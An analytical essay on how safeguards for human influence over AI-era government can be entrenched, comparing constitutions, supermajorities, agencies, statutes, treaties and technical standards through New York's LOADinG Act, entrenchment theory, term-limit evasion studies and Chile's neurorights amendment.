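# Making safeguards for human influence hard to repeal: constitutions, supermajorities, agencies, statutes, treaties and technical standards compared

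## What does it mean to entrench a safeguard for human influence?

A simple majority in a legislature can usually pass a law one year and repeal it the next. Lawmakers who want a rule to outlast them try to make it harder to change than an ordinary law, which lawyers and political scientists call entrenchment. The most familiar method is to put the rule in a constitution, but governments also use treaties, independent agencies and two-thirds voting requirements. Sometimes they make sure that a large, organised group of people would lose money if the rule were repealed.

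Entrenchment now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. If AI systems take over much of the work of government and business, people may lose some of their say over both. A safeguard for human influence is a rule that protects people's ability to decide, contest or reverse what governments, firms and AI systems do.

One safeguard for human influence is a rule that a person must have the final say on a claim for a welfare benefit. New York State passed a similar rule in 2024. The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, barred state agencies from using an automated system in delivering public benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. The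 Act put this duty on agencies but gave claimants no personal right to demand a human reviewer, and its definition of a benefit excluded federal programmes.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2024, with the review rule due to start a year later. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, a newsletter item, reports that on February 14, 2025 she signed an amendment removing the rule. A second act restored part of it in December 2025, and two months later Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the state technology law* (2026), which repealed the restored article. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a think-tank brief that follows the law through all four versions, neither form of the rule ever bound an agency. The same governor signed every version and the same senator sponsored them all, so the rule's opponents did not have to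 win an election to remove it.

Repeal is the most obvious way to defeat such a rule, but there are others. Legislators can amend it, for instance by striking the words that let the reviewer alter a decision, so that an official who only watches still counts as a reviewer. They can also delay it, and both New York repeals came between signature and starting date. An agency can ignore the rule without changing its text. The 2024 Act set no penalty and gave claimants no right to sue, so enforcement would have depended on someone else noticing a violation and acting on it. The agency's lawyers can reinterpret the rule, concluding that a clerk who approves four hundred recommendations a day has "reviewed" them. A government can also capture the enforcer by choosing who does the checking. The Act required agencies to assess each system's accuracy and bias every two years, but the people responsible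 for the human review signed the assessment, so whoever appointed them could have weakened the check.

Evasion means defeating a rule while its text remains in place. People can evade a rule by ignoring it, reading it narrowly, working around it or capturing its enforcer. Evasion needs separate attention because a rule can be very hard to repeal but quite easy to evade.

### Why adopt safeguards early?

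*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff the administration and fill the army and police, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Firms need workers, who spend their wages and so steer production toward things that people want. On this account, this dependence gives people at least as much control as the more visible means, voting and consumer choice, but people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. It can happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or ministry that replaces people follows its own incentives. Firms that grow rich from automation can also lobby for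 rules that favour more of it.

The paper's closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income that can be less responsive to its citizens because it taxes them less. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete, since even an oil monarchy needs people to staff its security forces. A state that automated those forces too would be something new, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate when or how fast that might happen.

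The paper says that intervention is possible now and that disempowerment may break the usual means of correcting course, but it does not say that safeguards must come first. That is a short inference: if people's bargaining power is going to fall, they should write the rules while they still have it. But the same argument gives reason to doubt that the rules will last. A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to keep the promises it made when it did, and the paper expects civil liberties to become easier to roll back. Passing a safeguard early therefore achieves little unless something keeps it in force. One can accept this without accepting the whole forecast, as long as one thinks that the people a rule protects may later be weaker, relative to those it restrains, than on the day it passed. That has happened many times without AI, so older constitutional and political history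 is relevant here.

The paper groups its proposals under four heads:

- Measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.
- Limiting AI influence, through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI autonomy in particular domains and on AI ownership of assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and social norms against unaccountable AI.
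- Strengthening human influence, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand AI systems or their outputs, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining.
- Research into how whole systems made up of people and AIs could stay answerable to people, which the authors call "ecosystem alignment".

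A legislature could write many of these safeguards into law, most directly the limits on AI. New York's review rule was one such limit. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Every limit forgoes some of the value AI could provide, and the more it forgoes, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Countries that adopt limits unilaterally may also fall behind others.

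### Formal and functional entrenchment

Lawyers often use the word "entrenchment" without defining it. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) starts from the idea that someone has made political change harder than it otherwise would be, then considers what baseline to measure that difficulty against. One baseline is an ordinary majority vote, and another is the difficulty of creating the rule. The United States Constitution is clearly entrenched by the first baseline but perhaps not by the second, since its adoption also took supermajorities. The first is more useful here because a later government considering repeal cares about the votes it needs now.

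A rule is entrenched when a present majority would like to change it but cannot, or can do so only with unusual difficulty. A rule can last a long time without being entrenched. Laws against murder, for example, last because nearly everyone wants them, and Levinson and Sachs would not call them entrenched.

Formal entrenchment makes a rule harder to change by setting a more demanding procedure for changing it. The standard example is Article V of the US Constitution, under which an amendment ordinarily needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Functional entrenchment leaves the repeal procedure unchanged but alters who has the power, or the interest, to keep the rule. The standard example is Social Security, the American public pension programme, which Congress could abolish by ordinary statute. The programme gave older Americans an income to defend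 and the means to organise, although they had not been especially powerful or politically active before it existed. President Franklin Roosevelt intended something of the kind and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

Levinson and Sachs concede that Social Security may have lasted simply because most people continued to want it. If so, it is no more entrenched than the laws against murder. To find out, we would need to know whether a majority today would enact the programme afresh, and nobody has held that vote. Most claims of functional entrenchment are open to the same doubt.

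Besides creating beneficiaries, a government can entrench a policy by weakening the groups likely to attack it, changing who lives and votes in its territory, or handing decisions to a body that its allies control. It can also alter the physical world. In an example that Levinson and Sachs borrow from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park but cannot pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature could let cyclists back in, but it would have to pay for new paths.

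The LOADinG Act's job protections may be a small case of functional entrenchment. Alongside the review rule, the Act barred agencies from using automated systems to displace employees or take over their existing duties. These protections survived every revision and spread from state agencies to school districts, public universities, counties and towns. Unions supported them. The Public Employees Federation (2025), which represents 54,000 state workers, urged Hochul to sign the expansion, and another union told its members that it had worked closely with lawmakers on the wording. Benefit claimants seem to have had no comparable group defending the review rule.

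That reading needs some caution. The bill that the union asked Hochul to sign also restored human review, so union support did not save every provision in it. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated the changes in private, and the sponsor explained them by saying that parts of the first version were unnecessarily burdensome. The Manhattan Institute, which supplies the fullest history, opposes the job protections and has its own reasons to stress union influence. The protections also have not lasted long enough to prove much, and their sunset clause ends them on July 1, 2028 unless legislators renew them.

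Still, they preserve some human decisions as a side effect of protecting jobs. Until that date, an agency may not give an AI system the duties of a caseworker who now decides claims. This is a poor substitute for the original rule. It doesn't cover decisions that agencies had already automated, and it gives the worker, not the claimant, a reason to complain. The statutory definition of an AI system also excludes basic rule-based automation, which may let agencies work around the restriction.

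### Six devices and two tests

Lawmakers who want a safeguard to last have six main devices. They can put it in a constitution, or require a supermajority, such as two-thirds, to change it. They can give it to an independent agency whose head has removal protection, so the government can dismiss that person only for stated causes. They can pass an ordinary statute with a default, a rule that applies when nobody acts. For example, a statute might forbid an AI use until a regulator authorises it, so that deadlock leaves the safeguard in place. They can bind the country by treaty. Or they can get engineers to build the safeguard into a technical standard, such as a file format that records which official approved each decision, so that removing it would mean paying to replace equipment and software that already use the standard.

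| Device | Who must agree to undo it | Who enforces it | Usual form of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional provision | Whoever the amendment clause names, often a legislative supermajority plus voters or states | Courts | New readings of the old text; friendlier judges |
| Supermajority requirement | The stated share of the legislature, such as two thirds | The legislature's own officers, and courts where they review procedure | An ordinary law, decree or budget that empties the protected rule |
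| Independent agency | Usually a legislative majority to abolish it; a finding of cause to dismiss its head | The agency itself, with courts behind it | Loyal appointees, vacant posts, small budgets |
| Statute with defaults | An ordinary majority, plus the executive where it has a veto | Agencies, courts, and anyone with a right to sue | Waivers, late starting dates, non-enforcement |
| Treaty | Often the national government alone, after a notice period; sometimes parliament too | Other member states, international bodies, domestic courts | Reservations, narrow readings, slow compliance |
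| Technical standard | The standards body, and in practice the makers and users who would have to switch | Buyers, certifiers, and the failure of incompatible products | Private extensions, disabled features, a rival standard |

The entries describe typical arrangements, which vary by country. A rule can be much harder to repeal than to evade. Amending the US Constitution requires the agreement of thirty-eight states, but five Supreme Court justices can change what a clause means in practice. Levinson and Sachs regard reinterpretation by courts, politicians and the public as the most important way American constitutional law has changed. The enforcement column also lists almost only people, and AI could make enforcement less dependent on them.

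An entrenchment device is worth using only if the safeguard survives when its opponents hold power and people can still correct it if it turns out to be mistaken. New York's review rule never faced opponents in power, because its own sponsor and the governor who had signed it removed it. The job protections have not faced them either.

The second test matters because a safeguard can be wrong. If automated systems someday decide benefit claims faster and with fewer errors than caseworkers, as they might, mandatory review would keep poor people waiting for money. The Manhattan Institute makes a related complaint about the job protections, citing a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. Self-reported time savings are weak evidence about the quality of benefit decisions, but the general worry is sound. Entrenchment makes bad rules hard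 to remove as well as good ones, and it lets past majorities overrule present ones.

Entrenchment can also preserve the absence of a rule. Levinson and Sachs find that both American parties use the same tools for opposite ends. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans cut back the bargaining rights of public unions, which mostly support Democrats, while Democratic governments in Illinois and California extended union rights to new groups of workers. Opponents of AI safeguards could likewise write a ban on human-review requirements into a treaty, or require a two-thirds vote for any new restriction on AI. They might not need any legal text. Once an agency has automated its benefit decisions and dismissed its caseworkers, the software supplier has a contract to defend, and a later government that wants people to make those decisions again must first hire and train them.

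## Why would a majority bind its successors, and why would they comply?

Legislators who entrench a rule can't easily adjust it, and they may come to dislike it while still in office. Scholars have two main explanations for why they do it anyway. The first is that a government can sometimes get more in return for a promise that would be hard to break. The second is that a majority expects to lose power and wants its policy to survive.

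### Promises that others can believe

If a government can break any promise without consequence, people will discount its promises. Lenders charge it more, and rebels have little reason to disarm in return for reforms. Economists call the solution credible commitment, in which a government limits its own freedom so that others can rely on it. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) describes the best-known example, from the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, English kings could seize property and default on loans. The reforms that followed gave Parliament control over the Crown's finances and made judges independent. On North and Weingast's account, these limits on the government's power reassured lenders, who accepted lower interest rates, and the government was able to raise more money.

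A second example, closer to safeguards for human influence, is the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended it to head off revolution. The poor could not stay mobilised forever, so the elites could have promised to redistribute wealth and then broken the promise once the crowds went home. Giving poorer people the vote was more believable because they would then help choose the government.

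People who want AI safeguards adopted early hope to do something similar. But Levinson points out a gap in Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, which he finds they discuss only in passing. If the poor would later be too weak to defend redistribution, it is unclear why they would be strong enough to defend their votes.

### Insurance against losing office

Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wins power in Washington, passes strict climate rules and expects to lose office soon. It might give broad powers to a sympathetic environmental agency, or create tradeable emission permits whose owners would lose money if a later Congress repealed the scheme. Either step would be a kind of insurance against losing power. Tom Ginsburg made this argument about constitutional courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that helps write a constitution has more reason to want a strong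 court if it expects to lose later elections than if it expects to win, because the court could protect it in opposition.

American history offers several possible cases. The political scientist Howard Gillman, whose work Levinson summarises, attributes the growing power of the federal courts in the late nineteenth century partly to Republicans who saw their electoral prospects worsening and wanted friendly judges to protect their economic policies. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Weingast similarly argue that Democrats in Congress, expecting to lose the presidency, used the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 to make it harder for agencies to move away from New Deal policies. Such motives are hard to establish, since a law on agency procedure can also be useful for ordinary reasons.

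This insurance can make an agency less effective. The political scientist Terry Moe, writing from 1989 onwards, argued that groups protect an agency by giving it a detailed mandate and rigid procedures, limiting political oversight and giving courts a larger role. These restrictions also hamper the group's own officials. Compromise can weaken the agency further, because opponents who can't stop its creation may still have enough votes to demand a worse design. Moe's example was the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. Unions wrote in procedures to force the agency to act, while business won concessions on its structure, including a separate research institute. Moe thought these concessions eventually crippled it. On this view, some agencies work badly because both supporters and opponents designed them with future political fights in mind.

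### Who gains most from insulating a policy?

Moe treated the danger of losing power as a general feature of democratic politics. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, varied that danger in two games between groups competing for office.

In each period, group A wins with probability γ and group B with probability 1 − γ. The winner puts its programme in place and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A group receives 1 when only its programme is running, 0 when only its rival's is, and β, which is between 0 and 1, when both are. Each group values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one.

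In the first game neither group can insulate anything, so a programme's only protection is the threat of retaliation. If A scraps B's programme, B will scrap A's whenever it governs from then on. Scrapping is therefore worth 1 + δγ/(1 − δ) to A: the full value now, and the full value again in each later period that A wins. Restraint is worth β/(1 − δ). A leaves B's programme alone when

β > 1 − δ + δγ.

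B's condition is the same with 1 − γ in place of γ. Both conditions must hold, and the stricter one is that of the group more likely to win. If δ is 0.9, β must exceed 0.55 when the groups have equal chances. It must exceed 0.91 when A wins nine times in ten, because A then has little to fear from a rival that rarely governs.

De Figueiredo concludes that cooperation is easiest when elections are most uncertain, and presents this as a correction to Moe. But when he considers groups that take turns in office on a fixed schedule, the threshold for cooperation falls slightly, to about 0.53, because retaliation is certain. The prospect of the other group governing is therefore what restrains each group, rather than uncertainty itself.

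The second game adds insulation. The first time a group governs, it can protect its programme permanently, but the programme is then worth only a fraction α of its normal value, because the group has tied its own hands. Suppose the rival doesn't insulate and each group scraps whatever it can. A group with probability p of winning will insulate when

α > (1 − δ + δp) / (1 − δ + δp + δβ(1 − p)).

The numerator is the programme's value without protection. The extra term in the denominator is what the group gains from keeping the programme in place while out of office. The table applies both formulas with δ = 0.9, and the last column also sets β = 0.5.

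| Chance of winning each period | β above which the group spares its rival's programme | Most of its programme's value it would give up to insulate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 5% |

A group that usually loses elections will accept insulation that badly hampers its programme, since otherwise it would have no programme most of the time. A group that usually wins would be hampering its programme for protection it seldom needs. De Figueiredo notes that because only weak groups hamper their programmes in this way, they may look less competent than their rivals when they do govern.

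De Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) concludes that in systems with many veto points (stages at which someone can block a change in the law), only electorally weak groups insulate their policies from their successors. It also argues that the conditions for insulation are rare, so electoral competition is not a main cause of inefficient government.

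De Figueiredo's disagreement with Moe is partly about what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo counts an election as most uncertain when the odds are even. He acknowledges that his model supports Moe if uncertainty instead means a high chance of losing. *Strategic Delegation*, an experiment with US state legislators, notes that political scientists still disagree about how to measure both uncertainty and insulation.

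The working paper's main example is the American tariff. Republicans controlled both houses in eighteen of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in five. Republicans generally raised tariffs and Democrats cut them, although the Republican act of 1909 was a reduction. In 1934 Democrats moved much of the power over tariffs from Congress to the president. On one reading, they expected even a Republican president, who answers to the whole country, to prefer lower tariffs than a Republican Congress would. The Republicans had never insulated their own tariffs. The case fits the model, but de Figueiredo chose it as an illustration. Democrats also held the presidency and both houses by 1934, so they were electorally weak only if judged by the preceding decades.

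### Why would the powerful obey?

De Figueiredo assumes that an insulated programme stays in place, but a new government could presumably repeal the insulation as well. Moe answered that American laws are hard to repeal because they are hard to pass, since the House, the Senate and the president can each obstruct a bill. In a parliamentary system, where one majority often controls the whole process, he expected legislated insulation to be of little use.

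Veto points help a group only if it still holds one. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party tried to keep its influence through the courts, and the new president, Thomas Jefferson, complained that it had "retired into the judiciary as a stronghold". Congress, controlled by his party, repealed the Judiciary Act that the Federalists had just passed, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court.

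Even a group that holds a veto point depends on everyone else respecting its veto. James Madison worried that written limits on government would be "parchment barriers", because real power lay with the majority. Levinson extends the worry to courts. Judges have no army, so anyone who relies on courts to enforce the constitution must still explain why people obey the courts. He argues that putting a rule in a constitution is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it last, and looks for reasons why powerful people might comply with rules they dislike.

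One reason successors comply is that they need others to cooperate. People with different interests often accept a settlement that none of them would have chosen, because fighting over a new one would leave them worse off. Weingast's 1997 article, "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law", uses this idea to explain how citizens restrain a ruler. Suppose neither of two groups of citizens can remove the ruler alone. He can abuse one group and stay in power as long as the other does nothing, perhaps because he shares the proceeds with it. If both groups resist abuse of either one, he can't. But a group that resists alone fails and suffers for it, so each has to expect the other to join in. A written rule helps by specifying in advance which acts both groups should resist.

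This explains how a text can matter without enforcing itself, and it suggests that a text will work better if everyone can see a breach at the same moment, as they can when an election is cancelled. Breaches of a requirement for "meaningful human review" are much harder to notice. An agency could halve the time its reviewers spend on each case, then halve it again, without there ever being an obvious day for people to protest.

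Coordination also fails when most people approve of the breach. Levinson imagines a president who, after a series of terrorist attacks, orders detentions without legal authority but with the support of most officials, most judges and a large majority of the public. The old limit no longer restrains anyone, whether one calls this breaking the constitution or changing it. Madison had said much the same in 1788. If a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, he argued, no written prohibition would stop the government from suspending the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court.

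Political parties may also obey because they expect to take turns in office. A governing party might leave an independent court or central bank alone because it will want that protection in opposition. As in de Figueiredo's first game, this works only if the parties care enough about the future, gain enough from restraint, agree on what counts as a violation, and expect the contest to continue. A party that thinks it can stop its rival from ever returning to office has no such reason to hold back. Veto points don't necessarily help. When de Figueiredo adds several institutions to the model, the stronger group's policies last longer through periods of divided control, which makes that group even less willing to compromise.

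Levinson's other explanation is sunk investment. Parties organise themselves around a federal system or a particular voting rule, and advocacy groups hire lawyers and learn how to win in court. Much of that effort would be wasted if the institution disappeared, so they defend it, much as pensioners defend Social Security. These investments usually grow with time, which helps to explain why old institutions are hard to remove, but it also means new ones have less protection. New York's review rule, for example, never took effect, so no agency had needed to train a reviewer under it.

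The same reasoning may explain why an institution that makes many decisions can be safer than a single policy. Levinson's example is a divided university faculty that can't agree on any individual appointment but defers to an appointments committee. Each faction loses some votes and expects to win others, and replacing the committee would mean endless fights. He doesn't claim this always holds, since a package of policies could sometimes work as well. Still, a right to human review may be safer with a court that the right's opponents need for other purposes than with a small office that does nothing else.

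In each of these explanations, a device lasts as long as some group that can punish a breach still wants the rule. Lenders can refuse the next loan, and a party in opposition can retaliate when it returns to office. Levinson also allows for habit, since people often keep to familiar arrangements without calculating what they would gain by changing them. Habit may keep a rule in place for some time after its defenders have weakened, but it seems a poor defence against a government that has decided to break the rule.

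If AI makes it matter less whether people withhold work, taxes or military service, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a safeguard against gradual disempowerment that relies on those threats could lose its force even if nobody amends it. It would last longer if some of its defenders had power that didn't depend on human labour, such as a rival party with a real chance of governing or a foreign state that could retaliate.

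## Do constitutional provisions hold against those who later take power?

Constitutions are usually harder to change than statutes, but countries often discard them entirely. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every national constitution in force between 1789 and 2006, and put the average lifespan at 17 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years. Politicians can therefore defeat a constitutional safeguard for human influence by amending or evading the clause, or by discarding the whole constitution.

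### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's own procedure for changing it, and as a replacement if they didn't. They treated a constitution as ended only when it was replaced or formally suspended. Amendments usually change the text much less than replacements do. Across 92 features, constitutions before and after a year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.53 for a constitution and its replacement. But the distinction is sometimes artificial. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

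Three researchers found 792 constitutions. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force. Leaving out those still in force would have made constitutions look shorter-lived than they are, so the researchers used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a constitution will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. They estimate that about half end within 18 years and only 19% last 50. The average lifespan is 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in the magazine The Sun, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert says the same researchers found an average of 43 years for democracies.

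The danger to a constitution peaks when it is around ten years old and again at around thirty-five, and constitutions don't seem to become stable until they are almost fifty. Levinson may be right that institutions gain defenders as people invest in them, but for constitutions this seems to take decades.

Elkins and colleagues explain why constitutions end by starting with a president or prime minister who wants to do something the constitution forbids. She can give up, change the text or its interpretation, or discard the constitution. Wars, coups and other crises make her more likely to discard it, although over half of constitutions survive even major shocks. Her choice also depends on how strongly other people would resist and how easily she could get what she wants within the rules.

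The researchers associate three features with constitutions that last longer. One is inclusion, meaning that the public takes part in writing or approving the constitution. People who took part are more likely to know what it contains and to defend it. Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention did last longer in democracies, but not in autocracies, where such votes probably persuade few people.

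A second factor is specificity, or level of detail. The researchers expected long constitutions to end sooner, because detailed commitments are harder to adapt, but found that they lasted slightly longer. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that detail is a sign that the parties trusted each other enough to agree on it. Detail also makes the rules clearer in a crisis and can include promises that powerful groups will want to defend. These explanations are plausible, but the original theory predicted the opposite result.

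The third feature, flexibility, seems to matter much more. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of reaching age fifty if it is one standard deviation easier to amend than average, and a 13% chance if it is one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also lasted longer where judges could review laws against them, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

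### Norway and the price of flexibility

A constitution can last longer if it is easier to change, because a leader who can lawfully amend an inconvenient article has less reason to get rid of the rest. Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and among national constitutions only that of the United States has lasted longer. An amendment must be proposed in one parliament and approved by two thirds of another, after a general election. Norwegian scholars count 316 amendments, made in 67 different years. Norway used them to extend the vote from property owners and civil servants to all adults, and to turn a monarchy in which the king governed into a parliamentary system. In 1851 it lifted the constitution's ban on Jews entering the country, and in 1956 the ban on Jesuits.

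Norway's constitution lasted partly because much of its content was changed or removed. The survival study measures how long constitutions last, not whether a particular rule survives, and a constitution can last two centuries while governments remove any clause that gets in their way. A flexible amendment procedure might help the constitution survive but let a government remove the safeguard. A rigid procedure protects the safeguard from amendment but gives a frustrated government more reason to replace the whole constitution. Which risk is greater probably depends on how much powerful people dislike the clause.

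It is also unclear how much the written procedure matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution predicted how often it amended its current one better than the amendment procedure did. They treat that earlier rate as a measure of amendment culture, a society's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. On this view, a two-thirds requirement could be a serious obstacle in one country and a formality in another.

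The 2007 study used each constitution's written amendment procedure to estimate how easy the constitution was to amend. If written procedures do little to predict how often amendments happen, we should be less confident that they explain the gap between 70% and 13%.

But the measure of culture has problems too. Countries often copy the old amendment procedure into a new constitution, so similar amendment rates under both may reflect the same rule rather than the same attitudes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* also observes that the measure makes American amendment culture look "fossilized" because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, which were in force for less than a decade. I read this literature as showing that the number of votes an amendment clause requires is a poor guide to how much protection it gives, not that procedures are irrelevant.

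### Term limits as a test

A presidential term limit is probably the closest thing to a direct test of whether a constitution can bind the powerful, because it applies to the most powerful person in the country and takes effect on a known date. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 occasions in 106 countries, from 2000 to August 2018, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. It counted 60 serious attempts to get around the limit, of which 40 succeeded.

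According to the study, about one third of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. The study counted 60 attempts among 234 presidents, which is only 26%, perhaps because some of those presidents left office early. The researchers had to use some judgement in deciding what counted as an attempt. They ignored jokes and passing remarks, and for informal proposals they looked for concrete steps by the president and signs of public unrest. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to help a past or future president rather than the one in office.

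| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution, although earlier research had found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and the 1990s. Versteeg and colleagues think the presidents avoided this partly because a term limit is so clear that anyone can tell when a president has stayed too long. China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it, but when Xi Jinping wanted the option of serving more than ten years, the Communist Party changed the text, with 2,958 of 2,964 legislators voting in favour. *Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), by Ginsburg,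 Melton and Elkins, also concludes that clarity very likely makes term limits easier to enforce.

Clear constitutional wording pushed presidents into using legal procedures, but they often got what they wanted that way. All sixteen attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add a term failed, probably because the strongest presidents asked for the most. A high threshold does little to restrain a leader whose allies already control the institutions that must approve the change. In Rwanda, an amendment needed the support of three quarters of each chamber and approval in a referendum. Paul Kagame's supporters won both easily, with over 98% of the popular vote.

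When amendments failed, it was usually because of public resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba dropped his amendment the day before it was due in parliament, after realising it might lose. The most effective movements brought together groups such as opposition parties, students, unions, businesses and clergy. Even where the amendment procedure was not a great obstacle in itself, it seems to have helped these movements by forcing the president to announce a plan and hold a vote. Resistance didn't always work. In Cameroon in 2008, opposition legislators walked out and dozens of people died in riots, but Paul Biya still got his amendment.

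The procedure for voting on amendments may matter too. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines how compliance with term limits depends on whether legislative chambers vote jointly or separately on amendments, using countries that democratised from the 1970s onwards. Suppose a president controls 150 of 200 seats in the lower house and 20 of 50 in the senate. He has just over two thirds of the votes (170 of 250) if the chambers vote jointly, but the senate can stop him if each chamber must reach two thirds separately.

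Success rates are a poor basis for ranking the routes, because presidents presumably choose the one they expect to work, and there were only a few attempts by any route other than amendment. The overall figures are also less bleak than they first appear, since presidents got past the limit on only 40 of 234 occasions (17%). Most terms ended without a serious attempt, though many of those were in countries where a president would have had little hope of succeeding.

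A term limit that holds once may be tested again. When Vladimir Putin's term ended in 2008, he kept control through a loyal successor, Dmitry Medvedev. By early 2020, he was preparing changes that would probably let him keep power after 2024, the term-limit researchers wrote in Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (2020). Elkins (2021) argues in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* that leaders who revise or scrap a constitution to escape one limit can make the constitution less stable, and that this instability encourages further violations.

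### Judges and unamendable clauses

Courts did little to stop these presidents. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, Colombia's Constitutional Court, that blocked an attempt, while Niger's court tried to and failed. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts, for example by reinterpreting the term limit or agreeing that a new constitution had restarted the count of terms served. Only one president's appeal to judges failed, because a regional court intervened.

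Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed an amendment that let Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, serve a second term from 2006, but in 2010 it stopped him from seeking a third. The judges reasoned that another term would weaken the checks on the president, partly because he would appoint more of the officials meant to supervise him. They relied on a doctrine that the power to amend the constitution doesn't include the power to replace it with something fundamentally different.

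Some constitutions state this kind of limit explicitly in unamendable clauses, which no majority can lawfully change. These clauses usually protect things like republican government, federalism or secularism. Norway's constitution was an early example, forbidding amendments that contradicted its principles or altered its "spirit". Germany's post-war constitution revived the idea, and courts in many countries have since developed it further. Judges normally have the last word on whether an amendment breaches these limits.

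An unamendable clause is only as reliable as the court that enforces it. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and declared that limit unamendable. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the limit could not be applied, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. A government can also replace the whole constitution. Tunisia's 2014 constitution had several specially protected provisions, as Ginsburg and Melton note, but President Kais Saied replaced the document in 2022 after taking on emergency powers. Hungary's governing party also wrote a new constitution, in 2011, without opposition support.

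Unamendable clauses can also protect the wrong thing. Fiji's 2013 constitution made its provisions giving immunity from prosecution unamendable. In 1669 John Locke helped write an unamendable constitution for Carolina, designed to preserve a feudal society and prevent democracy. Albert mentions it as an example of a supposedly perfect constitution that didn't last. If Prohibition had been unamendable, Americans would have had no lawful way to end it. This is a serious objection to making an AI safeguard unamendable, since the people writing it would know very little about the systems it might eventually govern.

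### Rights that have organisations behind them

Term limits concern one official and one date. Most proposed safeguards for human influence look more like constitutional rights, which governments often violate. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, who also led the term-limit study, use cross-country statistics, survey experiments and case studies to examine which rights make a difference.

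They found that governments behaved better, on average, where the constitution protected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to practise a religion, join a union or form a political party. They did not find the same pattern for rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech or freedom from torture. They argue that a government must face consequences for violating a right. Churches, unions and parties already have members, money and leaders, and they have a strong interest in defending the rights they need to operate. Individual victims may not know each other and may struggle to organise in time.

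This evidence has the usual weakness of cross-country comparisons. A country with strong unions may write union rights into its constitution but respect them for reasons other than the constitutional text. The explanation still fits the New York case quite well, because the union-backed job protections outlasted the review rule.

A constitutional right to a human decision would probably be hard to defend if it belonged only to individuals, because someone who loses a benefit might not know that software made the decision. Drafters could give unions, patient groups or claimants' associations their own right to inspect automated systems and to sue. Those organisations would then have a reason to defend the rule, though they might keep defending it after it had stopped being useful.

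### Chile's protection for brain activity

Chile tried to write a safeguard of this kind into its constitution in 2021. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and it requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Advocates often describe this as a protection for "neurorights".

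In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in a case against Emotiv, an American company whose headset records electrical activity in the brain. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company keeping his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

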